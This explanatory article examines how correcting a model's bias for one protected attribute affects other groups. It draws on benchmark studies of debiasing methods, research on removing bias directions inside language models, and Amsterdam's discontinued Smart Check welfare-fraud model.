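Lending is the obvious place to look for better practice, because US law has prohibited discrimination in credit for about 50 years. Black and colleagues interviewed staff from several regulated lenders, all of which had a team responsible for preventing discrimination. But one engineer said that firms tested mainly for race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics. The engineer said firms were "not very interested" in working out how to test for the rest, because regulators accepted what they already did. Another engineer had to consider many more groups and found it hard to reduce the gaps for all of them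 at once, so practice evidently varies. Two engineers' accounts cannot establish what is typical, and the researchers interviewed nobody from smaller lenders. The first account is plausible, though, because lenders can obtain an estimate of race much more easily than data on disability or national origin.

### When leaving a group out is defensible

Some groups are too small to measure. ProPublica's main COMPAS file covers 7,214 people, including 637 Hispanic, 32 Asian and 18 Native American defendants. Suppose a model flags 30% of each group. If the people in the file are a random sample of those whom the model might score, the approximate 95% margin of error is

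1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / n)

where n is the number of people in the group.

| Group | People | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 637 | ±4 points |
| Asian | 32 | ±16 points |
| Native American | 18 | ±21 points |

The formula is crude for groups as small as the last two, but the difference is still clear. A researcher can measure how often the model flags Hispanic defendants, so the size of the group doesn't justify deleting them. For Native Americans, the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 51%, so a researcher can't tell from the file whether the model treats them differently. False positive rates are even less certain, because they use only the people who did not reoffend.

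If researchers can't measure a gap, they have good reason not to draw conclusions about it, but that doesn't justify removing the people from the data. Simson and colleagues recommend reporting results for small groups together with their uncertainty. The problem also depends more on the size of the dataset than on the group. Native Americans make up 0.25% of the COMPAS file. In a company with a million customers, a group of that relative size would have 2,500 people, which is plenty if the company can identify them.

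The purpose of a test can also justify a short list. Wang gives the example of Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term "intersectionality" for discrimination that people experience because of a combination of characteristics. Crenshaw's original argument needed only four subgroups, Black and white men and women. Similarly, a lender that wants to know whether it complies with the law can test only for the attributes the law names. Its conclusions must then be limited to those attributes, because a lender that has tested only for race and sex has no evidence about how its model treats disabled applicants.

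A benchmark can cover more groups without testing for the prejudices that those groups actually face. Wang criticises one that started with 16 stereotypes, such as that women should not work in science or that Asians drive badly, and applied each of them to every group. It therefore includes sentences such as "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype.

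A defensible limit is based on the evidence, the law or the people the system affects. For example, splitting age at 40 makes sense for a US hiring model because federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination. A developer who splits age at 25 because an earlier paper did so has no such basis.

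## How correcting for one group changes results for others

How a correction for sex affects the gap between ethnic groups depends on whose decisions change.

Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, 100 in each of four subgroups, and approves 160 of them. It approves 50% of men and 30% of women. It also approves 50% of white applicants and 30% of non-white ones. To close the sex gap without approving more people, it approves 20 fewer men and 20 more women. The table shows three ways to do this.

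| Approvals per 100 applicants | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women | Sex gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Non-white men lose 20, white women gain 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| White men lose 20, white women gain 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| White men lose 20, non-white women gain 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

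A lender that measured only sex could not tell these three corrections apart, although one doubles the race gap and another removes it. Two of them also do not help non-white women, who started with the lowest approval rate and belong to the group the lender meant to help.

The new race gap, in percentage points, is

20 + 20 × (white share of the women who gain − white share of the men who lose)

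If the two shares are equal, the race gap stays at 20 points. The lender rarely sets these shares deliberately. They depend on who scores near the cut-off, because those decisions are the easiest to change. Many white men probably score well above the cut-off and many non-white women well below it. If so, the borderline cases are mostly non-white men and white women, and the easiest way to correct for sex also widens the race gap the most.

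### Which decisions a method changes

Reject option classification changes only predictions near the cut-off, giving the favourable outcome to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to everybody else. Suppose it is used to correct for sex, with a cut-off of 0.5 and an uncertain band from 0.4 to 0.6. A non-white man with a score of 0.58 loses his loan, and a white woman with 0.42 gets one. Chen and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why the method did badly in their tests, because predictions tend to be uncertain for people who are advantaged on one attribute and disadvantaged on the other.

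Some methods that change a model's outputs avoid this problem. Equalised odds processing, based on the work of Hardt, Price and Srebro, calculates for each group a probability of changing the decision, then picks people at random. Suppose the lender chose its 20 men at random from those it had approved, and its 20 women at random from those it had refused. About 60% of the men chosen would be white, but only 43% of the women, since most refused women are non-white. By the formula above, the race gap would shrink slightly, to about 17 points. This may be why the method seldom reduced fairness for the unselected attribute in Chen and colleagues' tests. The disadvantage is that some applicants with strong scores lose their loans at random.

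Fair-SMOTE changes the training data instead. It adds artificial people, modelled on the real ones, until every combination of group and label is equally common. Suppose the data contain 20 women who repaid a loan, 16 of them white. Adding 60 artificial women like them creates about 48 more white people who repaid, but only about 12 more non-white ones. The model can then learn a stronger link between being white and repaying. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* that adding, removing or relabelling examples alters the relationships between all the features and the label, and that developers have no good way to control the side effects.

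Other methods add a fairness requirement to the training process. Training then adjusts the model to meet the requirement with as little loss of accuracy as possible, and there is no penalty for widening a gap that the requirement doesn't cover. For example, a model trained to reduce a gap between men and women might give less weight to length of employment, which favours men, and more to neighbourhood, which favours white applicants.

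### How often the other gap gets worse

Chen and colleagues used five datasets, each of which records two protected attributes, such as sex and race. They corrected for one attribute, measured the gap between groups on the other, and then swapped the two. They used four types of model (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks) and three measures of the gap, which makes 120 scenarios for each correction method. They ran every experiment 20 times, each with a new random split into training and test data.

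In the study, fairness on the ignored attribute fell in 57.5% of scenarios on average. This figure counts any decrease, however small, so it is less alarming than it sounds. A method with no real effect on the ignored attribute would still appear to reduce fairness on it about half the time, because results vary by chance between runs.

Fairness for the ignored attribute worsened in 29.1% of scenarios under a stricter count, which includes only statistically significant changes with a large effect size. Effect size is measured with Cliff's delta, which compares every run with the correction to every run without it. The effect counts as large if the corrected model is less fair in at least 71% of these pairs, leaving ties aside.

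| Method | What it changes | Any worsening | Large worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta fair classifier | Training | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Reject option classification | Outputs | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Fair-SMOTE | Data | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Prejudice remover | Training | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| FairMask | Recorded attribute at prediction | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Outputs | 37.5% | 4.2% |
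| MAAT | Combines two models | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalised odds processing | Outputs | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Reweighting | Data | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Disparate impact remover | Data | 54.2% | 1.7% |

The methods varied so widely that the averages describe almost none of them. Five greatly worsened fairness for the ignored attribute in at least 40% of scenarios, while five did so in less than 5%. Reweighting did so in only three of 120 scenarios, and it worsened fairness by any amount in 49.2%, which is about what chance would produce. It can still widen another gap, as it did for Kamiran and Calders' ten job applicants, but it rarely did so consistently in datasets with thousands of people. All three methods that intervene in training did much worse than reweighting.

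An effect counts as large here if it is consistent, even if it is small in percentage points. A correction that widened the race gap by half a point in nearly every run would count. The table therefore shows which methods reliably cause harm, but not how many people they affect.

### When the two attributes overlap

If all the men in a dataset were white and all the women non-white, closing the sex gap would also close the race gap. Chen and colleagues reasoned that corrections should do less harm the closer a dataset is to this case. They measured how strongly being advantaged on one attribute was associated with being advantaged on the other, and how often fairness on the ignored attribute got worse. Across the ten combinations of dataset and attribute, the correlation between these two measures was −0.640, which supports the idea.

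The clearest case is a dataset of credit-card customers that records sex and age. Customers in the advantaged group for one attribute were slightly more likely to be in the disadvantaged group for the other (a correlation of −0.069). Fairness by age got worse in 84.1% of scenarios after a correction for sex, and fairness by sex got worse in 76.5% after a correction for age. In the COMPAS data, where the correlation was 0.068, the corresponding figures were 40.9% and 33.3%.

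The logic is sound, but there is little evidence for it. The ten combinations come from only five datasets, and in all of them the two attributes are almost uncorrelated (−0.069 to 0.101). Two of the datasets are consecutive years of the same US medical survey and have nearly identical correlations, yet correcting for sex worsened the race gap in 74.2% of scenarios in one year and 48.5% in the other. The correlation is therefore not an adequate substitute for measuring the second gap.

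### Correcting for two attributes at once

The obvious remedy is to protect both attributes. Chen and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy only slightly more than protecting one, with an average fall across the 11 methods of 2.0 percentage points rather than 1.8. The average fall in the F1 score, which is more sensitive to mistakes about the rarer outcome, nearly doubled but was still small, at 0.7 points with one attribute and 1.3 with two. The prejudice remover was an exception, with a fall of 7.4 points for two attributes.

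Some methods do poorly even when both attributes are specified. Chen and colleagues measured the widest gap between any two of the four subgroups. Reweighting for both attributes narrowed this gap in 90.0% of scenarios, and MAAT, which combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness, narrowed it in 98.3%. Reject option classification narrowed it in only 6.7%, and the meta fair classifier widened the gap in selection rates by 19 points on average.

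So lost accuracy is a weak reason to leave out a second attribute that the developer has already recorded. But these tests covered only two attributes with two values each, so they can't show what happens with five attributes.

### Methods that leave other attributes alone

Xiao and colleagues looked for a method that would correct bias on one attribute without affecting bias on the others. Their method, correlation tuning, changes the recorded group of some people in the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have the favourable label. The method picks about 33 of those 60 men at random and records them as women. The data then contain 67 men, 27 of them with the favourable label, and 133 women, 53 of them with the favourable label, so the rate is about 40% in both groups.

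Relabelling men in the data sounds like falsifying the records, and Xiao and colleagues advise using the altered data only for training. Relabelling limits the effect on other groups because each man keeps his own race, age, income and outcome, so the relationship between race and success in the training data does not change.

The study compared two versions of the method with five others, using ten combinations of dataset and attribute, six types of model and 20 runs. The first version relabels enough people to remove the correlation between group and label. The second searches for the number of relabeled people that best balances accuracy and fairness. The table gives the average change in the gap in selection rates.

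| Method | Gap on the selected attribute | Gap on the unselected attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | +3.6% | +97.2% |
| FairGenerate | −10.6% | +110.5% |
| LTDD | −29.2% | −1.5% |
| FairMask | −24.4% | −0.8% |
| MirrorFair | −50.9% | −1.5% |
| Correlation tuning | −57.4% | −0.9% |
| Correlation tuning with search | −46.9% | −0.4% |

Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which both add artificial records of people, roughly doubled the gap on the unselected attribute. Fair-SMOTE also did not narrow the selection-rate gap it was meant to correct, although it reduced the gap in true positive rates. The other methods changed the gaps on the unselected attribute by less than 5% on all three measures.

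An average near zero can hide changes in opposite directions. FairMask looks harmless on average here, but Chen and colleagues found that it worsened the ignored attribute with a large effect in 18.3% of their scenarios. Percentages can also make small changes look large, since a gap that grows from two points to four has grown by 100%. Even so, both studies show that Fair-SMOTE is a poor choice for anyone concerned about groups that were not chosen for protection.

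Low spillover also means that the unselected groups get no help. If the race gap was 20 points before a correction for sex, it will still be about 20 points afterwards. A developer who uses one of these methods avoids widening the gaps for the groups left out, but still needs a reason for leaving them out.

### Who loses when a gap closes

Correcting for a selected attribute also affects the people on its advantaged side. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks, 32 involving one attribute and 12 involving two. They used five datasets and the same four types of model as the earlier study, and measured the effects on each group separately.

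Across 256 combinations of method and task with a single attribute, the selection rate of the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%. The selection rate of the advantaged group fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%. Reweighting, for example, raised the average rate for the disadvantaged group from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the rate for the advantaged group from 48.9% to 44.6%.

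Chen, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, which is too strong if it means that every gain has an equal loss. MirrorFair, which combines the original model with a second one trained on data where everybody's recorded group has been switched, raised the overall selection rate by 2.3 points, so more people gained a favourable decision than lost one. In these results, most methods still helped one group partly at the expense of the other.

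Some of the gains are favourable decisions for people who did not qualify. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate, which measures these mistakes, rose in 60.9% of the combinations. The study treats this as a benefit, which is reasonable for a job interview but not for a loan that the borrower can't repay.

When the methods corrected for two attributes, the results were least predictable for the subgroups with intermediate rates of the favourable label in the training data. Chen, Li and colleagues ranked the four subgroups by this rate for each task, then counted significant changes in selection rate over 84 combinations of method and task.

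| Subgroup | Rate rose | Rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Most advantaged | 15 | 41 |
| Second | 23 | 25 |
| Third | 38 | 12 |
| Least advantaged | 57 | 4 |

This is much better than the worst case in the lender example, where the lowest-rated subgroup got nothing. But the second subgroup lost about as often as it gained, and in many datasets its members are already disadvantaged on one of the two attributes. In the lender example, they could be non-white men or white women.

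### Changing decisions for one group only

Chen, Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that people resist fairness policies if they think another group's gain is their own loss. They therefore tried a simple alternative, applying MirrorFair's corrected predictions to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else.

On the 32 single-attribute tasks, this version raised the advantaged group's selection rate in 19 and lowered it in one, compared with ordinary MirrorFair. The disadvantaged group did equally well under both versions in 31. The gap in selection rates was wider in 16 tasks and narrower in one, because the advantaged group no longer lost anything. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that this exposes a weakness in the usual fairness measures, which capture only the difference between groups. They have a point, since it is odd to prefer a model merely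 because it gives one group less and the other no more.

Someone has to grant the extra favourable decisions. This version raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair. Chen, Li and colleagues describe the one-point difference as marginal, but a lender would compare the new model with its existing one. A lender that now approves 400 of 1,000 applicants would have to approve 433, or about 8% more. With two attributes, the selection rate rose by 8.1 points.

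A court that uses a model to predict who will not reoffend has no fixed quota of favourable predictions, but the number of jobs, university places or loans from a fixed budget is usually limited. A lender with money for only 400 loans would have to refuse 33 people it would otherwise have approved, for instance by raising the cut-off for everybody. People just above the old cut-off would then lose out, and their race, age or disability again determines which other gaps widen.

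Approving more applicants doesn't prevent spillover either. In the four-subgroup example, the lender could close the sex gap by approving 40 more women without refusing anyone it had approved before. If all 40 were white, the approval rate would be 70% for white applicants and 30% for non-white applicants. The race gap would double to 40 points, just as it did when non-white men lost their loans.

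### Making everyone worse off

A gap can also narrow because a model gets worse for both groups, which philosophers call levelling down. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 80% for one group and from 85% to 79% for another, the gap shrinks from ten points to one, but neither group has benefited.

Chen, Li and colleagues summarise two studies of methods for reducing bias. Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found that methods for image classification lowered performance for all groups, and most of all for the group that had done best. Gaurav Maheshwari and colleagues studied images and text with several protected attributes and found that the methods harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off one.

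Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the size of the models is the cause. A large image model can fit its training data almost perfectly, so it appears to satisfy the fairness requirement on that data. It then fails to satisfy the requirement on new images, where its errors increase for everyone. Chen, Li and colleagues trained smaller models on tables of data. These models still made errors on 9% of the training examples on average, and the changes for each group were similar in the training and test data. This fits Zietlow's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the studies also used different methods and measures.

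The people affected by a correction most need to know each group's results before and after it, including the results for groups it ignored. A developer who reports only that the gap has narrowed leaves this out.

### Removing a "bias direction" from a language model

A language model has no column for sex or race to reweight, so one alternative is to alter its activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text as the model processes it. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for a direction that corresponds to gender, race or religion.

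Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, find the direction by giving the model pairs of phrases that differ in one respect, such as "He is" and "She is". They subtract the activations for one phrase from those for the other, repeat this for several pairs, and calculate the direction along which the differences vary most. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the activation for a new text, the corrected activation is

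h′ = h − (h · v) v

The product h · v is the amount of *h* that lies along the gender direction, so the formula subtracts that part from *h*.

Spillover occurs whenever two directions overlap. In a two-dimensional space, for example, the gender direction might be (1, 0), the religion direction (0.6, 0.8) and a text's activation (3, 4). The activation's religion component is then 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Removing gender changes the activation to (0, 4), which unintentionally reduces the religion component to 3.2. If the two directions were at right angles, the religion component would stay the same.

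Chand and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They removed the direction from a single layer of the model or from its last five layers. They also tried BiasEdit, which alters some of the model's weights, and prompting the model to avoid the bias. They applied these four techniques to ten models, each time targeting gender, race, religion or profession, for a total of 160 interventions. After each one, they measured all four kinds of bias.

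Their benchmark, StereoSet, gives the model a sentence and three possible continuations. One example introduces a Hispanic neighbour. The stereotyped continuation is that he doesn't speak English, the anti-stereotyped one is that he went to college and teaches, and the third is an irrelevant remark about dogs. Two percentages come out of this:

- Coherence is how often the model rates at least one of the meaningful continuations as more likely than the irrelevant one. The ideal is 100.
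- The stereotype score is how often it rates the stereotyped continuation as more likely than the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal is 50.

The benchmark combines them as

coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

On this combined score, the interventions significantly improved results for the bias they targeted in only 20.6% of cases. They significantly worsened results in 31.5% of the checks on the other three kinds of bias. Interventions against racial bias lowered the score for race by an average of 1.7 points and the score for profession by an average of 3.2.

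The combined score can fall because a model becomes less coherent, even if its stereotype score doesn't change, so these figures don't show that bias itself spread in 31.5% of the checks. For example, a model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72, which drops to 64 if coherence alone falls to 80. Coherence did fall in seven of the ten models, and the smaller models generally lost more. The stereotype score alone is a somewhat better measure of success on the target. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5% of runs, the prompt in 45.0%, and removing the direction in 42.5% with five layers and 35% with one.

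The study has other limits. The models have between one and seven billion parameters, and some, such as GPT-Neo and Llama 2, were already old in 2025. Only 78 of the test items concern religion, so one changed answer moves the religion stereotype score by 1.3 points. Religion showed both the largest helpful and the largest harmful spillovers. Chand and colleagues suggest this is because models entangle religion with other topics, but acknowledge that the small number of items could also explain it. They also cite critics who found that some StereoSet items contain spelling and grammatical errors or don't reflect a harmful stereotype.

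Some of the damage may come from how researchers remove the direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in preliminary tests that setting a component to zero, as in the formula above, left some models unable to give valid answers. They instead moved it to the midpoint between the averages for the two groups, such as men and women. In simulated hiring, this kept differences in interview rates by race and gender below 2.5 percentage points, and most of the models lost little general ability.

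Their tests also show the danger of assuming which group needs help. When they added realistic details about the employer, models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, by up to 12 points. A correction designed to raise rates for Black or female candidates would have widened those gaps. A developer can move everyone to the midpoint without knowing which group is ahead.

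### Tests from 2026

Newer studies have more mixed results, though most still use small models. Outside researchers can remove a direction only if they have access to a model's activations, which rules out most commercial systems.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied film recommendations by writing conversations in which a user hints at their race, gender or age without stating it, for example by mentioning Kwanzaa. The models recommended more films associated with the hinted identity. Yan and colleagues also included hints about two attributes in the same conversation, removed the direction for one attribute, and checked both.

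Across 18 settings on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, removing one attribute significantly reduced the film recommendations associated with it in seven. In three of those seven, recommendations associated with the other attribute did not change. The best result was on Mistral-7B, where removing gender cut gender-associated films by 16.9 percentage points and changed race-associated ones by only 0.4. On the same model, removing age cut age-associated films by 2.4 points but raised gender-associated ones by 2.7. On Qwen3-8B, race-associated and age-associated films fell together, by 13.0 and 10.4 points.

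Yan and colleagues subtracted the overlap between the two directions before removing either, so the kind of overlap in the two-dimensional example can't fully explain spillover. They also point out that some adaptation is useful. For example, a model that ignores age may recommend unsuitable films to a child.

Correcting for some groups can also reduce bias against others. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports a correction for only gender and race in three small BERT-type models. Scores also improved for categories that the correction did not target, including nationality, religion and physical appearance. However, the correction overcorrected one model, TinyBERT. Its overall score fell from 58.2 to 46.2 on a scale where 50 means no preference, so it now preferred anti-stereotyped sentences.

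Protecting every category doesn't make bias equal across them, though it seems to avoid trading one bias for another. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) covers diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one word after another. Training with a fairness term for all 11 social categories lowered the average bias. In most versions, the ranking of categories changed little, and bias remained worst for age, physical appearance, social class and disability.

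Any of these results can mislead if the test rewards a model for not answering. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, examined BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes. In some of its questions the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". For these questions the bias score is

share of questions answered × (2 × stereotyped share of those answers − 1)

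A model that answers 90% of the questions and gives the stereotyped answer in 60% of those cases scores 0.18. If it answers only 50% of the questions, with the same share of stereotyped answers, it scores 0.10 and appears less biased.

Li and colleagues removed a direction that separates stereotyped from other answers in Qwen2.5-7B, and the model's bias score on unclear questions, where the text does not give the answer, fell in all 11 categories. For religion, the small drop from 0.075 to 0.072 was misleading because the model answered fewer of these questions, 48.5% instead of 84.5%. By the score's formula, the stereotyped share of its answers rose from about 54% to 57%. On questions where the text gives the answer, that share rose from about 51% to 54%. Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern, as its score on unclear questions did not fall in any of the six categories tested, but its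 preference for stereotyped answers on clear questions fell in all six.

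## Amsterdam's welfare model: correcting for nationality alone

Amsterdam spent several years building a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city corrected the model for bias by nationality only, then let journalists examine the results for other groups. The case can therefore be used to test how correcting bias for one characteristic affects other groups in a real public service.

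### The childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority introduced an algorithm that scored claims for childcare benefit by their risk of fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, people without Dutch nationality received higher scores. Officials had to review each flagged claim but had no information about why its score was high. The authority suspended families' benefits and demanded repayment, which left some in debt and others evicted.

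In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. That figure comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that the Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality as a risk factor discriminatory.

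Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the scandal became public. "We've learned from the things that happened before us," Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists.

### The model and its measure of fairness

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. By Bodaar's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to make this first selection instead, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay it.

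The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application and labelled those above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

The city chose equal false positive shares as its measure of fairness, meaning that wrongly flagged people should make up the same percentage of every group. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so the burden should fall evenly. They considered equalising the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, but rejected it because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions and neglected the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

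Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The size of the gap also varied. The false positive share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants, while the false positive rate was 70% higher.

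The two measures differ because officials had judged a higher percentage of non-Dutch applicants to be worth investigating. Dividing the share by the rate gives the percentage of each group that did not need investigation, which was 40% (17.68 / 43.88) for non-Dutch applicants and 53% (13.70 / 25.86) for Dutch applicants. If the city had met its own standard exactly by cutting the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

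All four measures also depend on the officials' judgements being right. The city admitted that those judgements were open to interpretation, and Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that past investigations contain biases. If officials had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the model's "correct" flags were mistakes and the true gap was wider than the table shows.

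### Why nationality came first

In May 2022 the city's analysts tried the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias.

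Amsterdam had good reasons to start with migrants. They faced by far the largest of these gaps, and the childcare scandal had just shown how wrongful suspicion could harm migrant families. Most of the tests for a claim to protection also support starting with migrants, whether they consider past mistreatment, present need or this model's results.

But Amsterdam also had a reason to check for bias against parents, because it had once used a system called the Fraud Scorecard, which counted parenthood and gender as risk factors. Yet a city spokesperson told the journalists in 2025 that its bias analysis "did not look at" whether applicants had children, so the figures for parents come from Lighthouse Reports' investigation.

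The city's general guidance may not have helped. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) has developers start by identifying which groups a system might harm, then choose a measure of fairness. It lists 20 protected attributes, including pregnancy and civil status but not parenthood.

The division into Western and non-Western was a choice. *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, published on openresearch.amsterdam, explains why city analysts used the same division for a different model. They wanted to detect discrimination against people from particular countries, which a comparison of Dutch and non-Dutch people can miss. They followed the national statistics office, which counted Africa, Latin America, Turkey and Asia (except Indonesia and Japan) as non-Western. If Smart Check's developers used the same definition, they classed Polish applicants as Western and South Korean applicants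 as non-Western. A Dutch citizen with Surinamese parents and no second passport would also have counted as Western, although many victims of the childcare scandal were the children of migrants.

### What the correction changed

The developers reweighted the training data. Among applicants whom officials had judged worth investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the other applicants, they did the reverse.

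After the correction for nationality, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Among flagged applicants, the share flagged wrongly had already been higher for Dutch applicants, and this gap grew substantially.

Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The city had not examined this group, and it was equalising false positive shares rather than false positive rates.

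An invented example shows how weights based on nationality can affect parents. Suppose officials judged 100 of 250 Western applicants and 150 of 250 non-Western applicants to be investigation-worthy. Reweighting gives a weight of 1.25 to the 100 Western applicants with that label and the 100 non-Western applicants without it. Everyone else gets a weight of 0.83. Suppose also that officials judged 30 of the 60 full-time parents among the Western applicants to be investigation-worthy, and 14 of the 20 among the non-Western applicants.

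| Share labelled investigation-worthy | Full-time parents | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 55% | 49% |
| Reweighted data | 60% | 48% |

A model trained on the reweighted data would learn a stronger link between being worth investigating and the traits that distinguish parents, such as their housing situation. The example depends on parents being more common among the Western applicants, which may not have been true in Amsterdam.

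The city was pleased with the corrected model, which internal tests suggested was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Officials wrote in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics", although they could say this only about the characteristics they had checked.

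Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that correcting for migrants as a whole might leave bias against migrant women, and that correcting for migrant women might leave bias against those in certain postcodes. The figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained cannot show whether he was right, because they cover gender, age, citizenship and parenthood one at a time.

### The pilot

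The city used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though city documents give April as the start. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps were in the opposite direction from the first model's and the same direction as those the city had found among its own caseworkers.

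| Selection by | Nationality group more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model also failed at its main task. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations went up, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. But according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, though the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

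Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Some of the team had wanted another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### How much the choice of group explains

The evidence that the city's correction for nationality harmed parents is much stronger than the evidence that it harmed women.

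Lighthouse Reports compared the model's results for parents before and after reweighting. The weights were the intended difference between the two versions, so they are the most likely cause of the wider gap. This is uncertain because the published account does not include the number of parents, and a small group's false positive rate can change by chance when developers retrain a model. Reweighting probably did some harm in Amsterdam, but this does not show that it usually will, since it seldom did large and consistent harm to an ignored attribute in the benchmark experiments by Chen and colleagues.

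The result for women is different. Before the pilot, the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged women more often. The weights were the same in both tests, so something else must have changed to reverse the gap.

The reversal by nationality may have arisen because the pilot's applicants were new, or because of the threshold for flagging them. More than half of the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the benefit population. A model trained on such data will tend to score ordinary applicants too high, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that the pilot's threshold was too low. Lowering a threshold adds wrong flags in every group, but most in groups with many people just below the old threshold. Two groups can therefore have equal false positive shares at one threshold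 and unequal shares at another. Lighthouse Reports still found the reversal by nationality harder to explain than the excess of flags.

Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points and the margin about 4.

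Reweighting may well have contributed to the reversal for nationality, since it was designed to move scores in that direction and could have moved them too far for the new applicants. To find out, the city would have to compare both versions of the model on the same pilot applications. The corrected model's pilot results and the first model's earlier results come from different applicants, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reweighting.

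The city also did not have caseworkers make their own selection from the same applications, according to Lighthouse Reports. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. The accounts may differ because, according to the city's register entry, an enforcement officer checked the applications that the model had flagged. Such a check can catch the model's mistakes, but it does not show whom a caseworker would have picked without the model.

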